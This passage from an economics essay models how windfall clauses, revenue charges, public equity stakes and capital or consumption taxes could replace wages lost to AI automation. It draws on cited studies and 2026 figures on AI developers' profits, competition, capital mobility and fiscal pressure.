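| Wages | $60 trillion | $55 trillion | −$5 trillion |
| Capital income | $40 trillion | $55 trillion | +$15 trillion |

Owners gain $5 trillion more than AI adds to output, because that part of their gain used to be wages.

The firms bound by the promises earn $2 trillion in pre-tax profit on $4 trillion in revenue, so their capture share is 20% of the $10 trillion gain. That profit is more than six times what Nvidia currently earns in a year. Their 50% profit margin is high, though Nvidia's operating margin was about 67% in its latest quarter.

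### What each design pays

Under the 2020 clause from O’Keefe and colleagues, a firm in this economy owes nothing on its first $110 billion of profit, 1% on profit from there to $1.1 trillion, and 20% above that. If one firm earns the whole $2 trillion, it pays:

1% × ($1,100 billion − $110 billion) + 20% × ($2,000 billion − $1,100 billion) = $189.9 billion

If four firms earn $500 billion each, none reaches the 20% bracket. Each pays 1% of $390 billion, or $3.9 billion, for a total of $15.6 billion. If twenty firms earn $100 billion each, they are all below the first threshold and pay nothing.

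A 3% charge on $4 trillion of revenue raises $120 billion. If the firms pay out all their profit, a 5% stake earns $100 billion and a 50% stake earns $1 trillion.

The table divides each payment among 8.3 billion people, and then among 340 million Americans in case one country keeps all the money.

| Design | Yearly payment | Per person worldwide | Per American, if only Americans are paid | Part of lost wages covered |
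|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 clause, one firm | $190 billion | $23 | $559 | 3.8% |
| 2020 clause, four firms | $16 billion | $2 | $46 | 0.3% |
| 2020 clause, twenty firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3% of revenue | $120 billion | $14 | $353 | 2.4% |
| 5% stake | $100 billion | $12 | $294 | 2% |
| 50% stake | $1 trillion | $120 | $2,941 | 20% |
| All profit of the bound firms | $2 trillion | $241 | $5,882 | 40% |
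| A third of the rise in capital income | $5 trillion | $602 | $14,706 | 100% |

Even if the bound firms gave away all their profit, they would replace only 40% of the lost wages. A third of the rise in capital income would replace all the lost wages. The income a promise draws on therefore limits its size before the percentage does, and negotiating a higher percentage from the same few firms can't close the gap.

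The payment from the 50% stake would depend on how highly investors value the firms if the fund followed Sanders's rule of paying out 5% of its value each year. At 20 times their profit, the firms are worth $40 trillion, the public's half is worth $20 trillion, and 5% of that is the same $1 trillion. At 10 times profit, the payment would be $500 billion. At 30 times, it would be $1.5 trillion, more than the fund's half of the profit.

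A promise looks much more adequate if it pays people in only one country. If Americans suffered 27% of the wage losses, roughly the US share of world output, they would lose $1.35 trillion. A 50% stake paid only to Americans would replace 74% of that, but none of the $3.65 trillion lost by people elsewhere.

### More firms, and more competition

Splitting the same profit among more firms changes only the windfall clause's payout, but a market with more firms usually has lower total profit. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models an industry in which profit from market power is inversely proportional to the number of equal-sized firms. If all $2 trillion is profit of this kind, four competing firms would earn $500 billion between them, and customers would keep the other $1.5 trillion through lower prices. If costs and sales volumes didn't change, revenue would fall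 to $2.5 trillion.

| Design | One firm | Four firms share $2 trillion | Four firms compete and earn $500 billion in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 clause | $190 billion | $16 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 3% of revenue | $120 billion | $120 billion | $75 billion |
| 5% stake | $100 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% stake | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $250 billion |

Applying the clause to the firms' combined profit would restore the full $190 billion in the middle column but collect only $3.9 billion in the last. The revenue charge's payout falls by the smallest percentage because competition lowers revenue proportionally less than profit.

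A larger payment doesn't make monopoly better for workers. Nayebi warns that concentrated markets also lock in customers and keep out new firms. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model a monopolist that keeps its price high, which slows the spread of AI. Wages fall less for the workers whom AI can replace, but the economy also produces less. They find that every group of workers can be better off under competition if the government redistributes the gains.

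### A higher or lower capture share

The next table keeps the AI gain at $10 trillion and varies how much of it the bound firms receive. It assumes revenue is always twice profit.

| Design | Capture share 5% (profit $0.5 trillion) | 20% (profit $2 trillion) | 50% (profit $5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 clause, one firm | $4 billion | $190 billion | $790 billion |
| 2020 clause, four firms | $0.6 billion | $16 billion | $160 billion |
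| 3% of revenue | $30 billion | $120 billion | $300 billion |
| 5% stake | $25 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| 50% stake | $250 billion | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

When the capture share falls from 20% to 5%, the charge and the stakes pay 75% less, while the one-firm clause pays 98% less. If the capture share is instead two and a half times as high, the four-firm clause pays ten times as much, because each firm then enters the 20% bracket.

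The revenue charge is less sensitive to a fall in profit than it appears in the table if the fall comes from higher costs. If profit fell to $500 billion while revenue stayed at $4 trillion, the charge would still raise $120 billion, but that would be 24% of the firms' profit instead of 6%.

The bound firms could replace all the lost wages only if their capture share were at least 50%, and at 50% they would have to give away all their profit. The capture share could be higher. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* sets the rent from AI at about an eighth of output and calls this the conservative case. An eighth of $110 trillion is $13.75 trillion, nearly seven times the profit assumed here. That is more than the entire $10 trillion gain, which is possible because owners also receive money that used to be wages. A 36% levy on that rent would replace all the lost wages.

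### A larger or smaller AI gain

The capture share in this table is 20% again, and the range of AI gains comes from published estimates. Payments are in billions of dollars a year.

| AI gain | Bound profit | 2020 clause, one firm | 2020 clause, four firms | 3% of revenue | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 2 | 0 | 18 | 15 | 150 |
| $10 trillion | $2 trillion | 190 | 16 | 120 | 100 | 1,000 |
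| $32 trillion | $6.4 trillion | 1,030 | 270 | 384 | 320 | 3,200 |
| $330 trillion | $66 trillion | 19,300 | 9,900 | 3,960 | 3,300 | 33,000 |

From the smallest gain to the largest, payments from the charge and the stakes grow 220-fold, in proportion to the gain, while payments from the one-firm clause grow almost 10,000-fold. The clause's payments are by far the most sensitive to the size of the gain, which suits its purpose of sharing a windfall but makes it a poor way to replace wages in ordinary circumstances.

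Wage losses don't grow in step with the AI gain. If output grew by only $1.5 trillion and the labour share still fell to 50%, workers would lose $9.25 trillion in wages, and the bound firms' entire profit would cover 3% of that loss. If output grew by $32 trillion and the labour share also fell to 50%, total wages would rise by $6 trillion.

Workers could lose heavily again if AI did nearly all work. If output reached $430 trillion and the labour share fell to 5%, wages would fall from $60 trillion to $21.5 trillion, a loss of $38.5 trillion. The one-firm clause would cover half of that, the four-firm clause about a quarter, the 50% stake 86%, and the 3% charge and the 5% stake about a tenth or less. The rate would matter more than the base here, because the bound firms' profit of $66 trillion would exceed the wage loss.

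Promises based on AI profits therefore work worst when AI replaces many people without making the economy much richer. Jackson and Kanik find a similar problem at the beginning of the transition. Suppose AI can do a job for 1% less than a person. The seller might earn a 1% margin on the first 1% of those jobs it takes over, or 0.01% of the total wage bill. Everyone who still does that job has to accept about 1% less pay to compete, so workers lose about a hundred times as much as the seller earns.

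As AI improves, the seller earns a bigger margin on more jobs, and its profit eventually exceeds the workers' loss. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, this happens for a monopolist only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when businesses first started using it. Until then, a tax on AI profit can't fully compensate the workers, so the government also has to tax other people whose incomes AI has raised, such as the engineers who build it or the owners of the energy, land and data it needs.

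### From a target to a rate

Working backwards from the amount needed gives the rate:

rate = amount needed ÷ base

Jackson and Kanik distinguish two targets. One is to keep the workers whom AI replaces as well off as they were before. In the scenario, this requires $5 trillion to bring total wages back to $60 trillion. The other is to share the gain equally, so that workers keep their old 60% share of the economy. In an economy of $110 trillion, that share is $66 trillion, so workers would need another $11 trillion. The table adds a modest target of $500 billion, a tenth of the lost wages.

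| Base | Size | Rate for $0.5 trillion | Rate for $5 trillion | Rate for $11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the bound firms | $2 trillion | 25% | 250% | 550% |
| Revenue of the bound firms | $4 trillion | 12.5% | 125% | 275% |
| Rise in capital income | $15 trillion | 3.3% | 33% | 73% |
| All capital income | $55 trillion | 0.9% | 9.1% | 20% |

Any rate above 100% is impossible. The other rates are minimums, because they assume that the base doesn't shrink when part of it goes to the government or to the promised payments.

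No tax office could tax only the rise in capital income, because nobody can observe what owners would have earned without AI. A 9.1% tax on all capital income would raise the same $5 trillion, but a landlord who had gained nothing from AI would also pay it. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that taxing only AI firms would require someone to define an AI firm or work out how much of each firm's profit came from AI.

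A promise with a trigger needs a higher rate than one without to collect the same amount. To collect $500 billion from the single firm under the 2020 thresholds, the rate on profit above $1.1 trillion would have to rise from 20% to 54%. Four firms with $500 billion each in profit would all fall below that threshold, so collecting the same total from them would require raising the rate in the bracket below from 1% to 32%.

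Targets for cash payments can be very expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The total is also two and a half times the bound firms' worldwide profit in the scenario.

Nayebi estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund a smaller payment of $12,000 per American adult, or about 11% of US GDP. If the public receives 14.5% of AI income after costs, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as automation before AI. If the public receives 33%, the estimate falls to 3.2 times.

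The estimate for the lower rate can't be right. Nayebi assumes that running AI costs 60% of the income it generates, so a 14.5% share of the remainder would give the public 5.8% of AI income. For that to equal 11% of GDP, AI income would have to be 190% of GDP, which is impossible because Nayebi's model counts AI income as part of GDP. At a 33% share, AI income would have to be 83% of GDP, which is possible but extreme. With costs this high, the public would need at least 27.5% of AI income after costs to fund the payment, however productive AI became.

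Replacing wages with capital income would also reduce tax revenue, because most countries tax wages more heavily than capital. Suppose governments collect a third of wages, about the OECD average in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, and 15% of capital income, the rate Dynan and colleagues assume for American income from AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | $20 trillion | $18.3 trillion |
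| Tax on capital income | $6 trillion | $8.25 trillion |
| Total | $26 trillion | $26.6 trillion |
| Total as a share of output | 26% | 24.2% |

Tax revenue rises by about $600 billion, but it would have to rise by $2.6 trillion to remain the same share of the economy. The $2 trillion shortfall is more than ten times what the clause collects from a single firm.

Whether governments need that $2 trillion depends on what people expect from public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union after automation has raised output by about 12%. If schools and hospitals expand as people get richer and want more of them, budget deficits grow by nearly 1% of output, even though wages rise in the main version of the model. If governments keep services at their old level, deficits shrink by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3%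 without increasing deficits, but people would want 11.3%.

### Why a rate can't stay fixed

A rate that meets its target today may miss it later. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax rate needed to protect workers' old income first rises and then falls, because eventually a small part of a much larger economy is enough. The rate needed to share the gain equally keeps rising as AI widens the gap in pay. In this scenario, if output grew further to $120 trillion and the labour share stayed at 50%, wages would return to $60 trillion and protecting workers' old income would cost nothing. Keeping their share at 60% would cost $12 trillion.

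The base can also change. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality more at first than a general capital tax would, because fewer people own AI than own other capital. But in their model, as income shifts from AI software to hardware, a 3% token charge would raise less and less relative to the economy, and no realistic rate increase could make up for that.

Growiec and colleagues would therefore tie a basic income to total capital income. A fixed payment of about $600 to each person in the world would cost 9.1% of capital income in the scenario but 1.2% in the $430 trillion economy, where recipients would have fallen far behind the owners of capital.

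### What the rate does to investment

In their most disruptive scenario for the United States, Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the capital income from AI is the normal return on new investment. The other half comes from existing assets and from profits above the normal return. In theory, a government could take all of that half without discouraging new projects.

If the same split applied to the bound firms, it would leave $1 trillion to share, enough to replace a fifth of the lost wages. If it applied to the whole $15 trillion rise in capital income, it would leave $7.5 trillion, and replacing all the lost wages would take two-thirds of that.

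Most taxes can't separate the two halves so neatly. If investors need a return of 10% after tax, a tax on all returns raises what a new project has to earn:

required return before tax = 10% ÷ (1 − tax rate)

At a rate of 9.1%, a project has to earn 11% to go ahead. At 33% it has to earn 15%, and at 50% it has to earn 20%. A $100 million data centre that would earn $12 million a year would go ahead only at the lowest rate. A broad base can therefore raise more money at a lower rate, which stops fewer projects.

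Ordinary corporate tax does less harm than this calculation suggests. Korinek and Lockwood explain that companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, and these deductions nearly exempt the normal return from tax. Raising the corporate tax rate would therefore discourage less investment than a new tax on all capital income, but the deductions also shrink the corporate tax base.

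A steady consumption tax avoids the problem in another way. It takes the same percentage whether people spend now or invest and spend the proceeds later, so it gives them no reason to invest less. If workers in the scenario spend all $55 trillion of their wages and owners spend half of their capital income, or $27.5 trillion, a 6% tax on the combined $82.5 trillion would raise $5 trillion, but workers would pay two-thirds of it. To replace workers' wages with money from owners, the government would have to collect 18% of what owners spend.

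Some proposals aim instead to stop firms from automating too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines whether sharing profits with workers could do this. A firm that replaces its staff saves their wages, but the whole industry loses sales when those people spend less. Shared profits return some of that spending to the industry. But if workers spend part of the money elsewhere, a firm would have to share more than its entire profit to correct the problem.

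In the same model, a firm that chooses how much to share keeps the most profit by sharing nothing, whatever its rivals do. The model leaves out the goodwill and easier hiring that O'Keefe and colleagues give as reasons to sign. Those benefits could justify paying 1% of profits, but they seem unlikely to persuade a firm to give up half its profits, the share needed to replace a fifth of the lost wages.

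## When sharing fails because the gains go to owners it does not reach

In the common scenario, the bound firms earned a fifth of the AI gain and couldn't avoid paying out of it. Either assumption could be wrong, because the profit might never reach those firms or might leave them before anyone collects. Wages and wage taxes might also shrink, and the people with most reason to insist on payment could lose the power to do so.

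### Competition removes the developers' profits

A developer can charge well above its costs only while customers can't get something as good elsewhere, and in 2026 they often can. 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, reports that the top four developers were within 25 points of one another on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. With a 25-point gap, people prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time. First place had changed hands 21 times in 39 months. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price in June 2025, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%.

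Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. 心怡 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share, because customers only need to know that they could switch.

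Customers do switch AI providers. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that hundreds of engineers at the software company Rippling used Anthropic's models for 57% of their coding work in May and OpenAI's for 16%. OpenAI undercut Anthropic on price, and the two companies have since swapped positions. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers are containing their costs while getting as much or more out of AI.

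Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A 3% charge on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would have raised $510 million. Customers therefore gained more from one quarter's price cuts than the public would have from the charge.

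In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) accepts that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but expects developers that stay ahead to make money anyway. Anthropic's results give this view some support. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter while OpenAI was charging less. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, but its costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching staff donations.

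Price wars also end. Alibaba cut its prices by 97% during the Chinese price war of 2024, and others cut theirs even more. Some weaker developers then gave up, and many of the survivors raised their prices. 心怡 notes that the Chinese company Moonshot priced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 at the standard rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. So far, then, competition has reduced developers' profits without eliminating them.

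If it did eliminate them, customers would receive the gain through lower prices, but lower prices are a poor replacement for a wage. If AI cuts a worker's pay from $40,000 to $20,000, prices have to fall by half before the worker can buy as much as before, and if the pay falls to zero, no price cut is large enough.

In such a market, a windfall clause and a stake in AI developers would both pay almost nothing. A charge on developers' revenue would raise some money, though less as prices fell. Revenue from a tax on everything people buy would keep its value best, because it doesn't depend on anyone's profit margin and each dollar would buy more.

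### Suppliers and users of AI keep the profit

Developers' suppliers can earn a great deal even when the developers don't.

| Company | Period | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (models) | January–March 2026 | −$9.3 billion |
| Anthropic (models) | July–September 2026 | −$0.6 billion |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | August–October 2026 | $77.5 billion |
| Samsung and SK hynix (largely memory chips) | Average quarter, first half of 2026 | about $90 billion |

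The OpenAI figure comes from Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, which puts the company's revenue that quarter at $5.7 billion. The periods differ, and the developers' losses partly reflect spending on models they haven't sold yet. But the gap is large, with Nvidia keeping about 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit while Anthropic lost about 3 cents.

Developers have also already committed much of their future income to others. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and others for compute. Nolan puts its total commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, at $895.4 billion, or thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams calculates that Anthropic needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup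 the spending.

Cheap models benefit the suppliers, because people use more AI when they pay less for it, and that takes more chips. 心怡 thinks this explains who supported the open letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang published in July 2026 in favour of open-weight models. Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI, which makes its money by selling models, signed only after people noticed its absence.

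Energy companies and landowners currently receive much less. Valenti's figures for the Stargate campus in Abilene imply an electricity bill of about $475 million a year. If its 400,000 chips rented for $3 an hour, they would bring in $10.5 billion a year, and electricity would cost less than 5% of that. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimate that owners of natural resources of all kinds receive around 5% of world income. They expect this share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

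Economists like taxes on land because owners can't reduce the supply of land or move it abroad. In the common scenario, income from natural resources is 5% of world output, or $5.5 trillion, so governments would have to take 91% of it to replace the $5 trillion in lost wages. A tax on land could therefore contribute a lot, but it would have to be almost confiscatory to replace all the lost wages by itself.

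Gains are hardest to measure at the companies that use AI, since their accounts don't separate the profit that AI brings in. Suppose a bank pays $5 million for tokens and saves $50 million in wages. It keeps $45 million until competitors force it to lower its prices. A promise that binds only AI developers covers at most the $5 million.

The suppliers' advantage may not last. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on compute it bought at short notice, and is building its own infrastructure to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Patience reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has had trouble with its debts as interest rates rise. If chips become plentiful, profit could move back to the developers or on to their customers.

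Nobody can say in 2026 which link in the chain will be the profitable one in 2036, but a promise that covers the whole chain would include it. Altman's 2021 levy would cover the whole chain because it takes shares in every large company. So would a fund that owned the whole stock market or a tax on all capital income. Adding Nvidia to a windfall clause would also help, although Nvidia would owe only about $2 billion a year under the 2020 brackets.

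### Owners reinvest the profit or move it

A company can spend its earnings before they count as profit. Accountants generally deduct the cost of training a model immediately but spread the cost of a data centre over several years. Suppose a developer would have made $150 billion in profit but spends $100 billion of it on training its next model. It reports a profit of $50 billion and owes nothing under the 2020 clause. It could do this every year as long as the race with its rivals continued.

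Reinvestment doesn't hurt shareholders if the new model is worth what it cost, because the money stays in a company they own. A public stake therefore keeps its value, though the public may wait a long time for cash. As in Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with a forest, leaving capital to grow can be the best policy for the public, provided that somebody eventually has the right to withdraw some of it.

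Capital moving abroad is a bigger threat to taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor can't move the existing factories but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in an economy of robots building robots, this takes about seven months.

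They expect capital to become easier to move for other reasons. A factory today needs skilled workers nearby, but a fully automated one could go almost anywhere, including international waters or outer space. If equipment becomes obsolete quickly, owners can also leave a country by not replacing it there. Today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can punish them, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful to threaten.

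Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide progressive tax on capital. They see only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments cooperate, for instance by catching countries that break the agreement. Their pessimism seems justified, but less ambitious rules could still help. For example, a tax based on where customers live doesn't change when a data centre moves, and a 5% stake in a company includes 5% of its factories wherever they are.

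The profits may go to a company in which the public has no shares. Trammell and Patel point out that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that take customers from established ones. While those firms are private, usually only founders, early staff and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, which small investors can't easily value.

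A promise that names today's companies could therefore miss the company that ends up with the gains. Sanders's bill avoids this by covering any company whose AI sales pass $200 million, though it discourages people from founding such companies. A lower percentage with the same automatic coverage would discourage them less.

Charities can also hold on to the gains. If its investments earned 30% a year, an American private foundation that paid out the usual minimum of 5% would still grow by more than 20% a year. A promise that sends money to a foundation therefore needs a minimum payout that rises with the foundation's returns.

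### Wages stop rising with output

Even a promise with none of the problems above may be the wrong size if wages stop keeping up with economic growth. Three recent works explain how this could happen, but they differ on whether wages would fall.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks of varying complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on whether automation outpaces investment. If it does, too many people compete for the remaining tasks and pay falls. In the ten-task economy, the wage fell when machines took over two tasks, then recovered once investors had built enough machines.

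Long-run wages depend on how complex human work can get. They may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse if there's a limit to the complexity of what people can do and machines reach it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy conclusion about pay. He assumes that AI can eventually do any job if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He separates work that growth can't do without, such as producing energy, from work that it can, such as hospitality or live performance. AI ends up doing all of the essential kind, possibly alongside people. A worker who competes with AI then earns:

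wage = output from one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose an AI accountant uses computing power that could otherwise produce $45,000 of output a year. A human accountant then earns $45,000 and no more, because hiring one frees compute worth that much for other uses. People in jobs that have not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI, since otherwise somebody would automate the job.

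In the long run, this wage stays the same while the amount of compute grows. Suppose workers earn 70 in total, while income from compute starts at 50 and grows by 20% a year. The labour share falls from 58% to 18% after ten years and to less than 4% after twenty, even though nobody's pay has fallen.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also proves that total wages in his model are at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn what they used to. In a competitive economy no such opportunity goes unused, so total wages can't be lower.

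Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find Restrepo's proof much less reassuring than it sounds. It compares workers' position with an economy that has no automation at all, so they could end up better off than in that economy but worse off than today. They also doubt that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. People in an AI-free zone would still need land, energy and minerals, and AI companies could bid up the prices. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in this case. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce may make the fall in wages worse.

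The transition Restrepo describes is also less smooth than the headline result implies. Total wages rise steadily if a shortage of compute holds automation back. But if automation is limited by which tasks AI can do, a group of workers can suddenly lose income when somebody automates the last task that only they could perform.

Restrepo compares the computing power of human brains, at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second each, with a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ for all the world's computers combined. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow to between 750,000 and 75 million times its 2023 level before his formula guaranteed a labour share below 10%. That is 20 to 26 doublings, which would take as many years if capacity doubled every year and about 60 to 80 years if it doubled every three.

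Thompson and colleagues give reasons to expect the slower pace. Yearly improvements in ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018, and AI chips face the same physical limits. But if AI needs far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, the labour share falls sooner. On the Substack empiricrafting, one of the two economists discussing Restrepo's paper started out more than 90% sure that the labour share would eventually reach zero. They also discuss how the eventual outcome can differ from what happens in any particular period, which matters more to people who need income in the meantime.

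Trammell and Patel focus more on what happens to owners than on wages. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital per worker rises by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital falls by about 20% relative to wages, so owners' total income falls by about 10% relative to workers'. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls by only about 5% relative to wages, so owners' total income rises by about 5% relative to workers'.

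Below an elasticity of one, the rich can't take an ever larger share of income just by saving more. Trammell and Patel believe this is how the economy has worked so far, and cite a supporting review of 2,419 estimates. They think AI and robots will push the elasticity above one. Returns would then no longer fall much as capital accumulated, and the people who started richest and saved most would grow steadily richer relative to everyone else.

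Even if everyone's wealth were invested in the same index fund, the US income Gini coefficient would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, well above the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which automation would do little to make more productive.

Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, stresses that most estimates of the elasticity are well below one. That is strong evidence about the past, and Trammell and Patel agree with it, but none of the estimates comes from an economy in which machines could do nearly everything. The better objection is that people prefer some work to be done by humans. Thompson and colleagues observe that nobody would watch machines play sport in place of athletes, because spectators value human struggle. If enough spending goes to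 such work, people remain a bottleneck and keep a substantial share of income.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic debates about advanced AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One here is that property law will keep working, so whoever owns the robots at the start still owns them later. Every promise of equity also depends on this assumption.

If Restrepo is right, workers as a group might be owed very little under a promise to replace lost wages, but they would be owed most of the economy under a promise to share the gain equally. A fixed basic income or a percentage top-up to wages would become trivial next to owners' incomes. The payment that Growiec and colleagues favour would keep up with those incomes because it is tied to total capital income. Public ownership of a fixed share of all compute would also keep up, and it resembles Restrepo's suggestion to treat compute as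 a public resource like land.

### Taxes on wages shrink as the need grows

Governments could try to make up for weak promises with taxes, but they rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a tax on labour could ever raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. A tax on labour can't raise more than total labour income, and it always raises less than that because people work less as the rate rises. The table uses an ε of 0.5 for illustration.

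| Capital share | Tax rate on wages that raises most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

No government would want to tax wages at these rates, so actual revenue would be much lower than the maximum. As the capital share approaches 100%, even the maximum approaches zero.

Revenue could still grow in absolute terms. If the capital share rose from 40% to 90% while the economy became five times as large, the maximum revenue would be slightly higher than before. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this possibility, but they think governments would still need other revenue because people judge fairness largely by comparison with others.

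The first proposed answer is to tax consumption. American taxes are about 25% of GDP and consumption is about two-thirds of income, so a 37.5% tax on everything people buy could replace all existing taxes. Many countries already have a value-added tax they could raise. Unlike a wage tax, a consumption tax at a constant rate also falls on existing wealth when its owners spend it.

This works only while people do the spending. If AI companies reinvest nearly everything, governments would need Korinek and Lockwood's yearly tax on AI capital, set at the human discount rate (1 − β, or about 4%). In the simple version of their model, the economy's growth rate doesn't affect the tax rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people in the future richer, so they need the money less, and these effects cancel exactly.

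They needn't cancel in reality. The general formula is:

tax rate = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

As before, β is how much people value next year's well-being compared with this year's. G is the factor by which capital grows in a year before tax, and σ is how willing people are to postpone consumption. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to the simple version. With β = 0.96, G = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives the 11% that Korinek and Lockwood report. They consider values of σ below 1 the most realistic, so 4% is probably too low for a fast-growing AI economy.

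The model assumes that the government can collect any tax it sets. It also assumes that the AI system that owns the capital can't move it abroad, hide it or lobby against the tax, and that the system reinvests the same fraction of its resources at any tax rate. These are strong assumptions about the most powerful owner in the economy, and Trammell and Patel's argument about mobile capital contradicts the assumption that the system can't move its capital abroad. The formula can guide how much to take, but it isn't evidence that anyone could collect that amount.

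Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to a nonprofit that owns an AI system and wants to benefit humanity. The nonprofit should spend a constant fraction of its resources on people every year, about 4% in the simple version, and reinvest the rest. Four percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would be $6.7 billion a year.

AI shares would protect governments against falling wage-tax revenue, as well as insuring workers. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public funds, windfall clauses and broad individual ownership of AI companies partly for this reason. A government that waits until wage-tax revenue has collapsed would have to buy the shares at the price they had reached by then, with less revenue to pay for them.

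### Workers lose their leverage, and outsiders have none

Samsung's workers won large bonuses because they could stop memory chip production by striking. They would lose that leverage if robots ran the factories. Trammell and Patel discuss a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to masses of workers who could organise. If that's right, people who lose their economic importance might then lose their political power. Thompson and colleagues share this worry and warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming influence over how income is divided.

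Promises to share gains are vulnerable long before AI replaces most workers. OpenAI's investors got rid of their profit cap in 2025, when workers still did nearly all the world's work and two attorneys general were reviewing the deal.

Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from being able to destroy things, and that AI may spread this ability widely. They also compare power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now maintain by going to the gym. Societies could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared. The comparison is appealing, but they don't say what those ways would be. If the public could secure its income only by threatening to release a virus, everyone would be in a terrible position, including the public.

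Their better argument is that redistribution could become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses. That reason disappears once machines do the work, and voters may have less sympathy for inherited fortunes than for earned ones. This is a good reason to protect democratic institutions, but a promise to share gains shouldn't depend on it.

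The safest design transfers the assets while workers still have leverage and leaves nobody with the power to take them back. It is harder to quietly confiscate shares that millions of people own individually than to cut a payment in a government budget, as Alaska's shrinking dividend suggests. But many people will sell their shares if they can, so a constitutionally protected fund may be better for those who would otherwise be left with nothing.

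People outside the countries that own AI have a worse problem, since they can't vote there. They may also lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machinery and methods make underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines can run without workers. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would then stay at roughly a twentieth of US income per person, however fast both grew.

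Natural resources would rescue only a few countries. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they would receive only about 5% of world income. Foreigners already own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries will become even more valuable than it is today, but they are less hopeful about it than about a worldwide capital tax.

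Among the promises so far, only one that names everyone in the world as a beneficiary would give the call-centre worker in Manila a claim, and it would need a distributor that no single government controls. A poorer country could also buy shares for a public fund without waiting for a promise. But the Philippines would need a fund of about $1.4 trillion, nearly three times its yearly GDP, to pay each of its roughly 115 million people $600 a year from a 5% return.
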